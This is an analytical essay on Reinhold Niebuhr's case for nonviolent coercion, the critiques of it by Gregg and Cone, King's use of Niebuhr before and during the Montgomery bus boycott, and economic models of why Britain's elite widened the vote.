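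Garrison is a poor example, at least on Niebuhr's own theory. Slaveholders had an enormous economic interest in slavery, and Niebuhr, who believed in collective egoism, should have expected them to unite in its defense however politely anyone addressed them. Garrison's insults may have increased the South's resistance, but they can't have been its main cause.

Niebuhr gave most weight to nonviolence's effect on bystanders. A ruling group tends to identify its own interests with public peace and order, and when rebels turn violent, neutral people tend to believe it. Nonviolence "robs the opponent of the moral conceit" behind this claim. Niebuhr called this conceit the most important intangible factor in a social struggle. He expected rulers to accuse any effective campaign of treason and violence, however peaceful, but thought they would mislead fewer people if it was nonviolent.

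This is a good answer to Richard's warning about weakening the weak. A group with few guns gives up little by not using them, and it may win over people who would otherwise support the police. The warning applies more strongly to a group that could win a short fight.

Niebuhr cited the 1931 negotiations between Gandhi and the viceroy, Lord Irwin, as an example of what nonviolence preserves. Although the British had jailed Gandhi during the salt campaign, the two men treated each other with respect and reached a settlement. Niebuhr thought this would have been unthinkable in a violent dispute of similar size. He overstated the contrast, because Britain had signed a treaty with Irish rebels in 1921 after more than two years of guerrilla war. Still, the guerrilla war killed many people, and a civil war over the treaty killed more.

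### Pressure or conversion

Pacifists who took up Gandhi's methods had to decide whether to accept Niebuhr's account of why those methods worked. Richard Gregg, an American, was among the most influential of these pacifists. He had practised law and spent seven years in industrial relations before he went to India in 1925, where he stayed for nearly four years. His book *The Power of Nonviolence* (1934) drew on Gandhi to explain how organised nonviolence could change violent opponents and replace war. Gregg quoted Niebuhr twice with approval but disagreed with him about what defeats an opponent.

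In the London edition of *The Power of Non-Violence* (1935), Gregg argued that fear divides people and so cannot give a society lasting unity. He thought resisters should persuade, chiefly by accepting suffering themselves. One of his main examples was a campaign at Vykom, a village in southern India where Brahmans kept Untouchables off a road past a temple. Reformers walked down the road with Untouchable friends and were beaten for it. When police closed the road, volunteers stood in front of the barrier in six-hour shifts, sometimes in monsoon water up to their shoulders. After sixteen months, in Gregg's account, the Brahmans said they could no longer resist the prayers made to them, and opened the road to everyone.

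Other cases in the same chapter look more like Niebuhr's kind of pressure. In Kotgarh, a district in the Himalayas, custom allowed officials and European travellers to make villagers carry their luggage for very little pay. In 1921 the villagers jointly refused all service and would not sell travellers food, which left travellers on that road with nobody to carry their bags. The district commissioner threatened the villagers and tried to divide them, then granted every demand within a few weeks. Gregg reports no change of heart by the commissioner.

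Gregg's account of Hungary is even harder to reconcile with his theory. Hungarians boycotted Austrian goods and refused to pay taxes until the emperor gave them a constitution in 1867. Gregg thought the campaign defective because of "some violence of inner attitude" among the Hungarians, yet it succeeded, so a loving spirit can't have been indispensable. (Austria had also lost a war to Prussia the year before, which weakened the emperor for reasons that had nothing to do with the boycott.)

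In practice, Gregg and Niebuhr recommended many of the same methods. Gregg called economic boycotts one of the weapons of mass nonviolent resistance and accepted that people might refuse to pay taxes. He thought nonviolence would work against racial domination, including the part that came from white pride and ignorance, as it did in other class conflicts. In some cases, he thought, members of both races would have to suffer and resist together, as the castes had at Vykom.

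Gregg has the stronger argument about what happens after a victory. If a merchant gives in only because he is losing money, he has a reason to go back on his word once the customers return. Birmingham's merchants did much the same with their segregation signs in 1962. Niebuhr's theory also predicts such reversals. He thought the weaker group needs enough lasting power to renew the pressure, whereas Gregg hoped that persuasion would make renewal unnecessary.

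### The forecast for Black Americans

Niebuhr recommended nonviolence to Black Americans largely because they would lose a war. He observed that Gandhi often defended nonviolence on practical grounds, as suited to a group with less power than its opponents. Niebuhr called it particularly strategic for an oppressed group that was "hopelessly in the minority". He accepted that, by the same reasoning, violence might serve goodwill if it could win quickly enough to avoid incessant war.

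Niebuhr wrote that Black Americans could not expect full emancipation "merely by trusting in the moral sense of the white race", and said he could speak on this point "with a dogmatism which all history justifies". White philanthropists had paid for many of the schools that educated Black leaders, and interracial commissions had cleared up misunderstandings. But in his view these efforts operated "within a given system of injustice". They could obtain better sanitation, police protection and schools, but they did not address disenfranchisement or the economic position of Black workers, because they asked only for what white people would concede without much antagonism.

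Niebuhr also firmly rejected armed revolt by Black Americans. White Americans outnumbered them by about nine to one, and he expected a revolt to inflame white prejudice and end in catastrophe. He thought nonviolence would reduce these dangers, though not remove them, and with enough patience and discipline would achieve "a degree of justice" that neither moral appeals nor violence could.

Niebuhr suggested that Black customers boycott banks that discriminated in granting credit, stores that took their money but would not employ them, and utilities and other public service companies that discriminated. He predicted "some measure of success" for these boycotts, and thought that refusing to pay taxes to states that underfunded Black schools might work equally well. Black shoppers in Chicago had already begun such a boycott in 1929, against stores that would not hire them.

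The parallel with India is weaker than Niebuhr made it sound. Gandhi's followers belonged to a vast majority under a small foreign administration, which could not run the country without Indian clerks, soldiers and taxpayers. Black Americans had no such leverage over the national economy. But in many Southern cities they were a large share of the shoppers and bus passengers, so particular businesses depended heavily on them. Boycotts could exploit that dependence, though a nationwide withdrawal of cooperation would have been far less effective than in India.

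Tax refusal was probably the worst of Niebuhr's suggestions. According to Gregg, when Austrian collectors seized the goods of Hungarians who would not pay, no Hungarian auctioneer would sell them. The government had to bring in auctioneers and then buyers from Austria, and soon the seizures cost more than the taxes were worth. An Alabama sheriff who seized a Black farmer's mule would have had no trouble finding a white auctioneer or buyer.

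Niebuhr had a further reason for confidence, based on generalisations about race that have aged badly. He thought that "the peculiar spiritual gifts of the Negro" would enable Black Americans to conduct such a campaign successfully. He wrote that they needed only to combine the aggressiveness of the young, without the vindictiveness, with the patience and forbearance of the old, without the lethargy. He also suspected that white people were fiercer beasts of prey than Asians and perhaps incapable of nonviolent conflict.

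Niebuhr had no evidence for treating patience as a racial gift. People who lived under the threat of lynching had good reasons to look patient. The stereotype also makes it easier for white observers to ask Black protesters for more forbearance than they would show themselves. Gregg explained the capacity for patience better, holding that the qualities nonviolent resisters need are "common human traits" which anyone can cultivate. He proposed developing them through training that would start with small refusals and include years of practical service by the leaders. Niebuhr's forecast does not depend on the stereotype, since on Gregg's account a disciplined boycott requires organisation and practice.

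### Cone on Niebuhr's later caution

Niebuhr was advising patience by the 1950s, when Black Southerners were organising the kind of campaign he had recommended. Cone, a Black theologian who taught for decades at Niebuhr's old seminary, examines this change in detail and credits Niebuhr with being unusually sensitive to racism for a white theologian. Niebuhr called racial hatred the most vicious of human vices and judged America "only a little better than the Nazis" on race. But he also described "separate but equal", the 1896 doctrine by which the Supreme Court had permitted segregation, as "a very good doctrine for its day". He reasoned that it gave the ablest of a "culturally backward" people a chance to disprove claims of innate inferiority. Cone regards such statements as a moral justification of segregation.

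When the Supreme Court ruled against segregated schools in 1954, Niebuhr praised the decision. He was also pleased when the Court called for desegregation "with all deliberate speed", a phrase that gave the white South time to adjust and, as Cone notes, an opening for delay. Niebuhr cited the novelist William Faulkner in support of going slowly. He admitted that victims of injustice would find this advice unappealing but still thought it wise. In Mississippi, white men murdered fourteen-year-old Emmett Till in 1955, and a mob lynched Mack Parker in 1959.

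King once asked Niebuhr to sign a petition urging President Eisenhower to protect Black children who were integrating Southern schools. Niebuhr declined and told his friend Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice, that such pressure would do more harm than good. He believed that white ministers from the South would be more effective, although in 1932 he had dismissed that sort of reliance on white conscience as hopeless.

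Cone attributes the failure to a lack of empathy, which he describes in Niebuhr's own words. In Detroit in the 1920s, Niebuhr heard a speech by Clarence Darrow, the lawyer who defended the family of Ossian Sweet, a Black physician, after a white crowd attacked their house and one of the family shot a man dead. Niebuhr thought Darrow's bitterness weakened the speech, but then reflected that bitterness is hard to escape for someone with "eyes to see and heart to feel" what others are too callous to notice. Cone believes that Niebuhr had the eyes to see Black suffering but lacked the heart to feel it as his own. A reviewer in The Christian Century writes that Cone treats Niebuhr as an example of a wider tendency in twentieth-century liberalism.

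Niebuhr's later caution doesn't refute his earlier argument, and in one way supports it. He had written that groups struggle to see the world from another group's position, and Cone observes that Niebuhr had this difficulty himself. If a white theologian who had thought so hard about racial injustice could still ask its victims to wait, Black Americans had little reason to rely on white people who had thought less about it.

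One weakness of judging methods by their results is that somebody has to predict the results, and a person who is not harmed by waiting can easily overrate the danger of acting. King made a similar point about Faulkner, in a reply that Cone thinks Niebuhr's own work had influenced. King wrote that it was hardly moral for someone to encourage others to accept patiently an injustice "which he himself does not endure".

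## How King read Niebuhr, from seminary to the Montgomery boycott

King was three years old when *Moral Man and Immoral Society* came out, and he grew up in Atlanta. In *Pilgrimage to Nonviolence*, a chapter of his 1958 book *Stride Toward Freedom*, he recalled passing places where mobs had lynched Black people and seeing police brutality himself. He would have known before reading Niebuhr that white people would not give up segregation just because they were asked. What he took from Niebuhr is harder to establish, partly because his own accounts of it changed.

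### Student essays, 1951 to 1954

The King Institute dates King's first encounter with Niebuhr's work to 1949, but King remembered starting to read Niebuhr in his last year at Crozer, which ended in 1951. By then he had heard a sermon on Gandhi by Mordecai Johnson, the president of Howard University, and had bought half a dozen books on the subject. Niebuhr's criticism of pacifism at first confused him.

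Kenneth Smith, one of King's teachers, assigned Niebuhr in a course on Christianity and society in the spring of 1951. An unsigned paper from the course, *War and Pacifism* (1951), argues that absolute pacifism leaves no grounds even for a police force, and that Gandhi's success against the British is no reason to expect nonviolence to succeed against the Russians. Many people have attributed the paper to King, but the editors of his papers are doubtful. King's handwriting is on the back, where he conjugated three French verbs, possibly during a break in a classmate's presentation. Smith later remembered King arguing that Niebuhr's emphasis on original sin was an inadequate basis for a theory of social change.

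In May 1952, as a doctoral student at Boston University, King handed in *Reinhold Niebuhr's Ethical Dualism*. The title refers to Niebuhr's use of one standard for individuals and another for groups. Individuals should aim at agape, a New Testament word for love that seeks another person's good and expects nothing in return. Groups cannot love this way, so a society has to aim at justice and may have to use coercion to get it. King found "very little to disagree" with in Niebuhr's analysis of society. He repeated, without objecting, Niebuhr's view that industrial injustice would end only when the exploited had power of their own to oppose their exploiters.

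King did object that Niebuhr neglected what agape could do in people, and that he had not explained how anyone develops spiritually or how agape becomes active in human history. The King Institute's notes show that King took this criticism almost word for word, without acknowledgement, from a 1945 article by Walter Muelder, who was dean of the university's School of Theology when King wrote this. A few lines later, King openly quoted the article's claim that Christian assurance can lift a fellowship above "the conflicts of individual and collective egoism".

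The essay is therefore better evidence of what King had read and approved than of what he had worked out himself. But the objection he borrowed is a good one. If a fellowship can teach its members to act unselfishly together, some groups are less selfish than Niebuhr thought. A protest movement might be one of them, though it does not follow that a white city government would be too.

The essay does not mention race. King quoted the opening of Niebuhr's tenth chapter but not the forecast for Black Americans a few pages earlier. His teacher, L. Harold DeWolf, gave the essay an A minus and wished King had taken the criticism further.

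In 1953–54 King wrote a longer essay, *The Theology of Reinhold Niebuhr*, and presented it to a discussion group called the Dialectical Society. In it he called Niebuhr's view of human nature "the necessary corrective" of a liberalism that had given in too easily to modern culture. He mostly criticized Niebuhr's doctrine, objecting, for example, that Niebuhr treated the resurrection as a symbol and was too agnostic about God to be as biblical as he supposed. King also asked whether Niebuhr left people any hope. He found some in Niebuhr's doctrine of grace, the help God gives to those who repent, but he read Niebuhr as placing that grace outside history, or at its edge. Grace of that kind is of limited use to people planning a protest, and King's later writing on agape placed it back within history.

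### Boycotts and marches before Montgomery

While King was growing up, other Black Americans were trying methods that Niebuhr had recommended, and some had started before he did so. The Chicago boycott of 1929 grew into the "Don't Buy Where You Can't Work" movement, which spread to New York, Washington and other cities. In 1938 the Supreme Court ruled that a Washington group's pickets had the same protection from injunctions as people in a labour dispute. In 1941 Harlem residents boycotted two bus companies for about a month, until both agreed to hire Black drivers and mechanics. These results fit Niebuhr's prediction of "some measure of success", although the campaigns were strongest in Northern cities, where state law did not require segregation.

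A. Philip Randolph, the leader of the sleeping-car porters' union, pressured the federal government instead. In 1941 he threatened to bring tens of thousands of Black marchers to Washington unless President Roosevelt acted against discrimination in defence jobs. Roosevelt issued an order forbidding it, and Randolph called off the march. The next year, members of the Fellowship of Reconciliation founded the Congress of Racial Equality in Chicago to apply Gandhi's methods to segregation. They sat in at restaurants that would not serve Black customers, and in 1947 they sent Black and white men together on buses through the upper South. The pacifist A. J. Muste, who helped found the Congress, lectured at Crozer while King was there. King was moved but did not think Muste's position was workable.

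The theologian Howard Thurman, who had met Gandhi in India in 1936, was more interested in what oppression did to its victims. In *Jesus and the Disinherited* (1949), he asked what Jesus, a poor Jew under Roman occupation, could offer people with their backs against the wall. Thurman thought fear, deception and hatred would ruin such people from within, and that love could free them. He and Niebuhr were friends and may have influenced each other. In 1953 Thurman became dean of the chapel at Boston University, where King was still studying.

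### The comparison with the White Citizens' Councils

On 1 December 1955, Montgomery police arrested Rosa Parks, a Black seamstress, for refusing to give up her bus seat to a white passenger. The next morning E. D. Nixon, a railway porter and former head of the state branch of the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People, telephoned King to propose a boycott. Nixon said that only a boycott would make clear to white people that Black residents would no longer accept such treatment. King, who had been a pastor in the city for about a year, agreed that it would be effective.

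On Sunday, the day before the boycott was due to start, King read a newspaper article implying that the boycotters were copying the White Citizens' Councils, and he began to wonder whether the boycott was right. White Southerners had begun forming these councils in 1954 to resist desegregation. Members put economic pressure on its supporters, for example by firing them or refusing them credit. In Chapter 7 of the autobiography that the historian Clayborne Carson compiled from King's writings, King recalled asking himself whether boycotts were basically unchristian and whether good results could justify immoral means. He had to concede that the councils had often used boycotts to deprive people of basic necessities.

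King decided that the boycotters' purposes were different, because they wanted justice and compliance with the law. They meant "to put justice in business", he wrote, not to put the bus company out of business. He also thought of Henry David Thoreau, the American writer jailed in 1846 for refusing to pay a tax to a government that allowed slavery. Like Thoreau, the boycotters were withdrawing their cooperation from an evil system, and the company would suffer because it was part of that system. From then on King thought of the protest as "massive noncooperation" and rarely used the word "boycott".

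Calling the boycott noncooperation did not by itself distinguish it from the Citizens' Councils' economic pressure, since a banker on a Council might also have said he was refusing to cooperate with evil, meaning integration. But King's idea of noncooperation gives a reason to treat the two cases differently. A Black passenger who paid her fare and then stood beside an empty seat reserved for whites was helping to run a segregated bus, and by walking to work she stopped taking part. A banker who called in a farmer's loan because the farmer had signed a petition for integrated schools was punishing him for using a legal right, not withdrawing from something the banker had been made to do. The farmer might also have had nowhere else to borrow.

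King's claim that the company would merely suffer as part of the system is less convincing. The principle behind it, as Turner explains in *Nonviolence and the Politics of Liberation*, is that protesters are not morally responsible for injuries they do not intend, even if their boycott bankrupts a segregated bus company. The boycotters probably did not intend bankruptcy, since they wanted buses to ride, but like most boycotters, they did intend the company to lose money.

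King put it more frankly on Monday evening. He had just become president of the new Montgomery Improvement Association, and had less than twenty minutes to prepare a speech for several thousand people. According to the transcript in *MIA Mass Meeting at Holt Street Baptist Church* (1955), he told them that love was not enough without justice, and that besides persuasion "we've got to use the tools of coercion". In the next sentence he paired education with legislation, so he may have been thinking of laws as well as the boycott. He called his listeners "the disinherited of this land", using Niebuhr's and Thurman's word. He also rejected any comparison with the councils or the Ku Klux Klan, saying that nobody in the movement would burn crosses, drag white people from their homes or defy the Constitution.

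When King reconstructed the speech for *Stride Toward Freedom*, he left out his reference to the tools of coercion and promised "persuasion, not coercion". The two versions need not conflict, because the promise was about how the movement would treat Black passengers, and it could keep that promise while still coercing its opponents. At the time, newspapers were reporting that "goon squads" would keep Black passengers off the buses. That morning, police had arrested a student, Fred Daniel, for allegedly stopping a woman from boarding, a charge that was later dropped. But anyone who knew the speech only from the book would have missed how close King had come to Niebuhr's language.

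### What the boycott cost, and what the court decided

The boycott lasted 381 days. According to the National Park Service's *Montgomery Bus Boycott*, Black residents made up over 70 per cent of the city's bus passengers, and the first day's protest was 90 per cent effective. A New York Times report of 7 January 1956, which the Center for Civic Education reprints, said the bus company was losing 22 cents a mile. The city commission let the company raise the adult fare from 10 cents to 15.

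The boycotters also suffered. Some walked as much as twelve miles, and others depended on a car pool for which more than 200 people volunteered their cars. Police harassed the drivers. Someone bombed King's house while his wife and baby daughter were inside, and a grand jury indicted nearly ninety people, including King, under a 1921 state law against boycotts. After the buses were integrated, snipers fired at them and hit a pregnant Black passenger in both legs.

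The boycotters' first demands were fairly modest. They wanted courteous drivers, Black drivers on mainly Black routes, and seating in order of arrival, with Black passengers filling the bus from the back and white passengers from the front. This would have kept seating segregated, but nobody would have had to stand beside an empty seat. The Encyclopedia of Alabama's *Montgomery Bus Boycott* reports that the bus company supported an end to segregated seating, but city officials made no concessions, and talks broke down in January 1956.

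On 1 February, lawyers for a group of Black women filed a federal lawsuit, *Browder v. Gayle*, challenging segregation itself. According to the King Institute's *Montgomery Bus Boycott*, a federal district court ruled in June that bus segregation was unconstitutional, and the Supreme Court affirmed the decision in November. The boycott continued until the order reached Montgomery in December, and the buses were integrated the next day.

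One can fairly object that the lawsuit desegregated the buses and the boycott did not. The women could have sued without a boycott, and a federal appeals court had already ruled against segregated buses in a South Carolina case in 1955. The boycott was also in serious trouble by the end. According to the editorial notes to King's *Address to MIA Mass Meeting at Holt Street Baptist Church* (1956), a state judge halted the car pool on 13 November. King was in the courtroom that day when a reporter brought him news of the Supreme Court's ruling. The boycotters managed without the car pool for a month because they knew they had won. Without the ruling, they would have had to keep walking through the winter without knowing when the boycott would end.

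The boycott still affected what the lawyers asked for and what happened afterwards. Two months of refusals had shown that the city would not even soften segregation, so the lawyers had little reason to ask for anything short of abolishing it. The boycott also left an organised community ready to use the ruling. In Birmingham, where there had been no comparable boycott, police arrested Fred Shuttlesworth's followers that December for sitting in the white section, and the buses stayed segregated.

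The ruling wasn't a victory for moral suasion either, because legal argument convinced the judges, who then compelled a city government that remained unconvinced. The episode partly supports Niebuhr's view that no tribunal is impartial when its own social order is under threat. A state judge in Montgomery ruled for the city on the same day that nine justices in Washington ruled for the passengers, so the disinherited could get a fair hearing, but only from a court outside the local order.

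Montgomery is weak evidence that a boycott alone can make a white government desegregate. The boycott put pressure on the bus company, which could not repeal the segregation laws. The commissioners, who were defending those laws, lost little when the buses ran empty and could have lost white votes by giving in. Birmingham's campaigners later targeted merchants, who had more influence over their city.

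### King's reply to Niebuhr

King replied to Niebuhr in *Stride Toward Freedom*, published less than two years after the boycott ended. He complained that Niebuhr treated pacifism as passive nonresistance with a naive trust in the power of love, and called this "a serious distortion". King wrote that true pacifism was nonviolent resistance, and that Gandhi had resisted evil as vigorously as any violent man, but with love instead of hate.

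King's complaint fails as an answer to *Moral Man and Immoral Society*, because Niebuhr's ninth chapter had already drawn the same distinction and favoured nonviolent resistance. The complaint has more force against Niebuhr's later writing. By 1940 Niebuhr was arguing that Jesus had taught nonresistance, so Christians who used nonviolent pressure could not claim the Gospels as their authority. He still acknowledged that nonviolent resistance existed, but he and King disagreed about whether it or nonresistance should be called pacifism.

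King and Niebuhr had a more important disagreement about how a boycott works. King wrote that boycotts were "merely means to awaken a sense of moral shame in the opponent", and that the aim was reconciliation. Niebuhr thought they worked by restricting what the opponent could do. The Montgomery boycott supports Niebuhr's view. The bus company had a financial reason to want the dispute over, while the city commissioners, who had the most to be ashamed of, responded with what they called a "get tough" policy.

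King also gave means more moral weight than Niebuhr, who would not rule out violence in advance. In a passage criticising communism, King wrote that good ends can never fully justify destructive means, because "the end is preexistent in the mean". He thought people who created a community by violence would pass their bitterness on to it. This gives King a reason to reject violence even when it looks likely to win, and Niebuhr's argument has no such reason. King's claim is too strong as a general law, though. Turner points out that the United States was founded through violence and has lasted.

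Niebuhr also objected that nonviolence could succeed only against opponents with some degree of conscience, as the British had in India. King reported this objection fairly but did not directly answer it. He had come close to agreeing with it at Holt Street, where he told the crowd that they could not have protested like this in a totalitarian country and that the right to protest was the glory of American democracy. In Alabama, the conscience of local officials may have mattered less than the federal courts and a national press.

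King's main correction was still agape, which he now defined as "understanding, redeeming goodwill for all men". He distinguished it from romantic love and friendship, and thought it was nonsense to ask people to feel affection for their oppressors. Agape did not depend on whether the other person deserved it. King wrote that Black people must love white people because white people, who had also been damaged by segregation, needed that love to overcome their fears.

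In practice, agape meant that protesters should reject hatred, humiliation and revenge, and attack injustice instead of the people who carried it out. Turner finds this hard to reconcile with King's belief that people's actions express their inner disposition, which implies that unjust people create unjust systems and are not simply trapped in them. Turner concludes that King underestimated how far people are complicit in injustice. Niebuhr had been more candid on this point, admitting that sparing individuals was partly a tactic.

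Over the next two years King stated his case more modestly. In *Address at the Thirty-sixth Annual Dinner of the War Resisters League*, King (1959) repeated his definition of true pacifism but told his hosts that pacifists were often too optimistic about human nature and inclined to self-righteousness. He said they should see pacifism as "the lesser evil", not as sinless, a phrase he had also used in 1958. Niebuhr could have accepted most of this position.

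King (1960) reused the title of his 1958 chapter, *Pilgrimage to nonviolence*, for an essay that credited Niebuhr with teaching him about collective evil and left out the charge of distortion. He also admitted that nonviolence does not immediately change an oppressor's heart, and that many white people in Montgomery were probably still bitter. He wrote that it first changes the people who practise it, by giving them self-respect and courage they did not know they had. This claim is close to the objection he had borrowed from Muelder in 1952, and Montgomery supports it much better than the idea that nonviolence shames opponents. Thousands of people had kept up a demanding and almost entirely peaceful discipline for more than a year. They had a personal interest in better buses, but each could have ridden the buses while others walked.

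### How much King owed to Niebuhr

The most striking evidence for Niebuhr's influence is that King reportedly called Gandhian nonviolence "a Niebuhrian stratagem of power", a phrase quoted in the King Institute's entry on Niebuhr. If King said this, he privately took a much more hard-headed view of nonviolence than he did in print. But the entry cites only page 87 of *Parting the Waters* (1988), Taylor Branch's history of the civil rights movement, and no letter, sermon or interview of King's. The phrase does not appear in King's student essays on Niebuhr or in either version of his "Pilgrimage", so it is best treated as Branch's report.

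Keith Miller, a scholar of King's language, thinks Niebuhr contributed very little to King's thought. He believes the Black church had formed King's most important ideas before seminary, and that King did not need Niebuhr to warn him against optimism because Black Southerners met collective evil every day. Richard Lischer, who has studied King's preaching, suggests that Niebuhr was so dominant in American theology that King felt obliged to include him in accounts of his own intellectual development. James Cone also thinks the Black church and the political tradition of integration influenced King more than any white thinker did.

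King's own account of his childhood supports them. He had seen police brutality in Atlanta as a boy, so he is unlikely to have become "absolutely convinced of the natural goodness of man", as he claimed in 1960. The boycott's history supports them too. Nixon proposed it without citing any theologian, and King wrote that Montgomery did more to clarify his thinking about nonviolence than all the books he had read. King was not even fully committed to nonviolence when the boycott began. The King Institute's *Nonviolence* says he gave up the idea of armed bodyguards only with guidance from two experienced pacifists, Bayard Rustin and Glenn Smiley.

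Still, King copied Niebuhr's passage on the egoism of groups into both of his Boston essays, and in 1963 he cited the same idea in the *Letter from Birmingham Jail*. Experience could have taught him that white groups would not yield to appeals alone, but Niebuhr gave him a general explanation and a concise way to state it. Niebuhr's name also carried weight with King's readers. King wrote the 1960 essay for *The Christian Century*, whose readers had been arguing with Niebuhr for thirty years, and the *Letter* for eight white clergymen. They could dismiss a Black minister's experience as partisan more easily than the views of the country's best-known Protestant theologian.

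## The claim that privileged groups seldom give up privileges voluntarily

King wrote in the *Letter* that, historically, privileged groups seldom give up their privileges voluntarily, and he cited Niebuhr just afterward. People often misremember "seldom" as "never". King's claim could still be true if several aristocracies gave up their privileges voluntarily, but one such case would disprove the version with "never".

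### The wording from 1957 to 1964

King revised the *Letter* as it went through several printings in a few months. The American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker organisation, published it as a pamphlet. According to *Letter from Birmingham Jail* on Bhamwiki, an online encyclopedia of Birmingham, the Quakers had a manuscript from the minister James Lawson and printed 50,000 copies in May 1963. The Encyclopedia of Alabama's *Letter from Birmingham Jail* dates the *Letter*'s first appearance in the national press to 19 May.

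The early text of King's *Letter from the Birmingham City Jail* (1963) calls history "the long and tragic story" of privileged groups seldom giving up their privileges voluntarily, and cites Niebuhr's reminder that groups "are more immoral than individuals". By 12 June, when *The Christian Century* printed the *Letter*, King had changed "the long and tragic story" to "a historical fact" and "are" to "tend to be". In a note to the version in his 1964 book *Why We Can't Wait*, he wrote that he had polished the text but left its substance unaltered. The change to "tend to be" does alter the substance a little, because it allows for exceptions. It also brought King closer to Niebuhr, who had conceded in 1932 that the title *Moral Man and Immoral Society* drew the contrast too sharply.

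"Seldom" appears in both versions of King's sentence about privilege. Two sentences later, after citing Niebuhr, he wrote that the oppressor never gives freedom voluntarily and the oppressed must demand it. The cautious claim about privilege is hard to reconcile with the absolute one about freedom, because the freedom that Black Southerners wanted would take many privileges away from white people, including reserved bus seats and near-total control of the ballot. If groups sometimes give up such privileges voluntarily, then some oppressors do give freedom. Readers who remember "never" have merged the two claims, which is easy to do because they are so close together.

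King had also been less careful six years earlier. In *The Birth of a New Nation*, a sermon he gave in Montgomery, probably on 7 April 1957, he said that privileged classes never give up their privileges "without strong resistance" (King, 1957). He could have meant that the oppressed must resist or that the privileged resist before giving in. Just before this, he said that the oppressor plans to stay in control and that "that is where the strong resistance comes", which supports the second reading. But the rest of the passage calls for persistent agitation, which supports the first.

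King had just come back from Ghana's independence celebrations, and Ghana was his main example. The British had jailed the independence leader, Kwame Nkrumah, but his party won an election while he was in prison, and they released him to lead the government. After further agitation, in King's telling, the British saw that they "could no longer rule the Gold Coast", as Ghana was then called, and agreed to leave. But Britain was fighting a rebellion in Kenya at the time and could have fought in the Gold Coast too. It left because staying was no longer worth it, which is a weaker claim than King's that it could no longer rule. King also said it would be fortunate if people in power "had sense enough" to give up, which suggests he thought they might sometimes be better off if they did.

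### Three claims and how to refute them

People who quote King's sentence may be making any of three claims:

1. **The "never" claim:** no privileged group gives up a privilege unless somebody forces it to.
2. **The "seldom" claim:** privileged groups sometimes give up privileges unforced, but rarely.
3. **The cost claim:** a privileged group gives up a privilege only when keeping it would cost more.

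One clear exception refutes the "never" claim. In 1869 the all-male legislature of Wyoming Territory gave women the vote, although hardly anyone there had campaigned for it. A defender of the claim might reply that the legislators wanted publicity and new settlers, so circumstances forced them. But if the hope of a benefit counts as force, every concession is forced, because whoever makes one has some reason for it. The claim would then be true whatever happened, so a protester could learn nothing from it.

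To avoid this, we have to decide what counts as force before looking at the cases. A reasonable rule is that a group is forced when its opponents or their allies create the loss it is trying to avoid. This distinguishes a boycott from business advice. By this rule, nobody forced the men of Wyoming, so the "never" claim is false.

The "seldom" claim is harder to test because it is about frequency. We would need to know how many privileged groups gave something up without pressure, and how many held on or gave in to pressure. King offered no such count, and it would be difficult to make one. Historians have more to write about when there is a struggle, so quiet reforms are easy to overlook. So are the many privileges that last for centuries without serious challenge, and those cases support King.

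King's statement that the movement had not made a single gain without legal and nonviolent pressure doesn't show that the pressure caused the gains. Black Americans had been suing, petitioning and protesting for decades, so any gain was bound to come after some kind of pressure. Causation has to be shown case by case.

One version of the claim is that a group gives up a privilege only when it expects to lose more by keeping it. A group that gave up a privilege knowing that it would lose more by doing so would disprove this. But if relief from guilt counts as a gain, a slaveholder who frees his slaves out of remorse has gained more than he lost, and the claim can become impossible to disprove. So gains and losses should be limited to things like money, power and safety, which an outsider can estimate without guessing how guilty anyone feels.

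With that limit, the cost claim is the most useful of the three to someone planning a protest. A target's disruption cost is what it loses while a protest continues, and its concession cost is what it would lose by granting the demand. If the cost claim is right, protesters have to make the disruption cost larger than the concession cost. But the claim doesn't imply that protest is always necessary. A group can come to lose more by keeping a privilege than by giving it up, for reasons unrelated to the people the privilege excludes, and some economists think this happened when Britain widened the right to vote.

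### Why Britain's elite widened the vote

In the early nineteenth century, about one British man in eight could vote. Some towns with as few as a hundred voters had their own members of Parliament, while Manchester had none. Parliament extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884, by which time more than half of men could vote. Each time, politicians chosen under the old rules agreed to share power with people who had been shut out.

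Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argued that the threat of revolution forced Western elites to extend the vote. They mainly wanted to explain why elites gave the poor votes rather than money. They argued that the poor would not have believed a promise of money, because the elite would have had no reason to keep paying once the unrest had passed. With the vote, the poor could set taxes themselves, even when there was no unrest.

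In their model, the rich hold power, and in some years the poor are able to overthrow them. In such a year, the rich can hand over money, widen the vote or face a revolution that would cost them everything. For a poor person, a promise of money is worth less than the vote by

β(1 − q)T / (1 − β)

where q is the chance that revolution is possible in any given year, T is what the person gains from one year of redistribution, and β is how much next year's income counts compared with this year's. The gap is the value of all the payments that the rich would skip in quiet years.

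Suppose that redistribution is worth £10 a year to a poor family and that a revolution would bring it £5 a year. If revolution is possible one year in ten, the family can expect the rich to pay about one year in ten, so their promise to redistribute is worth roughly £1 a year over the long run. The family does better by revolting, and the rich have to offer the vote to prevent a revolution. If revolution is possible nine years in ten, the promise is worth about £9 a year, so the family accepts the money and the rich keep their political power.

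So the model oddly implies that poor people who are well organised and pose a constant threat may be less likely to win the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest this may explain why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the time, responded with a welfare state.

Acemoglu and Robinson considered three other explanations for the extension of the vote: that the elite's values changed, that rival factions within the elite wanted new supporters, and that the middle class drove reform. They accepted that all three probably played a part, especially in votes for women, but thought fear of revolution mattered most when poorer men gained the vote in Britain, France, Germany and Sweden. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) listed their paper among the work behind that year's economics prize, which they shared with Simon Johnson. The Academy credited the three economists with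 helping to explain in theory why societies adopt or reject institutions that promote growth, which does not settle how well the fear-of-revolution theory fits Britain.

The model fits the 1832 reform rather badly. In the model, giving the vote to only some of the excluded is useless unless it makes the poor a majority of voters, because otherwise they still can't make the rich pay. Yet after 1832 more than four in five men still couldn't vote. The model also assumes that any revolution the poor attempt will succeed, which British politicians had good reason to doubt. In April 1848 the Chartists, a mass movement for working men's votes, held a demonstration in London that many people had dreaded, and it came to nothing. Prince Albert wrote the next day, "We had our revolution yesterday, and it ended in smoke."

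The Prince's remark comes from Lizzeri and Persico (2004). *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* showed how an elite could gain from widening the vote even if nobody threatened it. In their model, politicians can spend public money on favours for particular voters or on things that benefit everyone, such as sewers. When few people vote, favours are the cheapest way to win an election. They go to the voters most likely to switch sides, while the rest of the elite pay for them and get none. Adding voters spreads favours too thinly to win elections, so politicians spend on things that benefit everyone instead. If most of the elite were getting no favours, most of them would vote to widen the suffrage.

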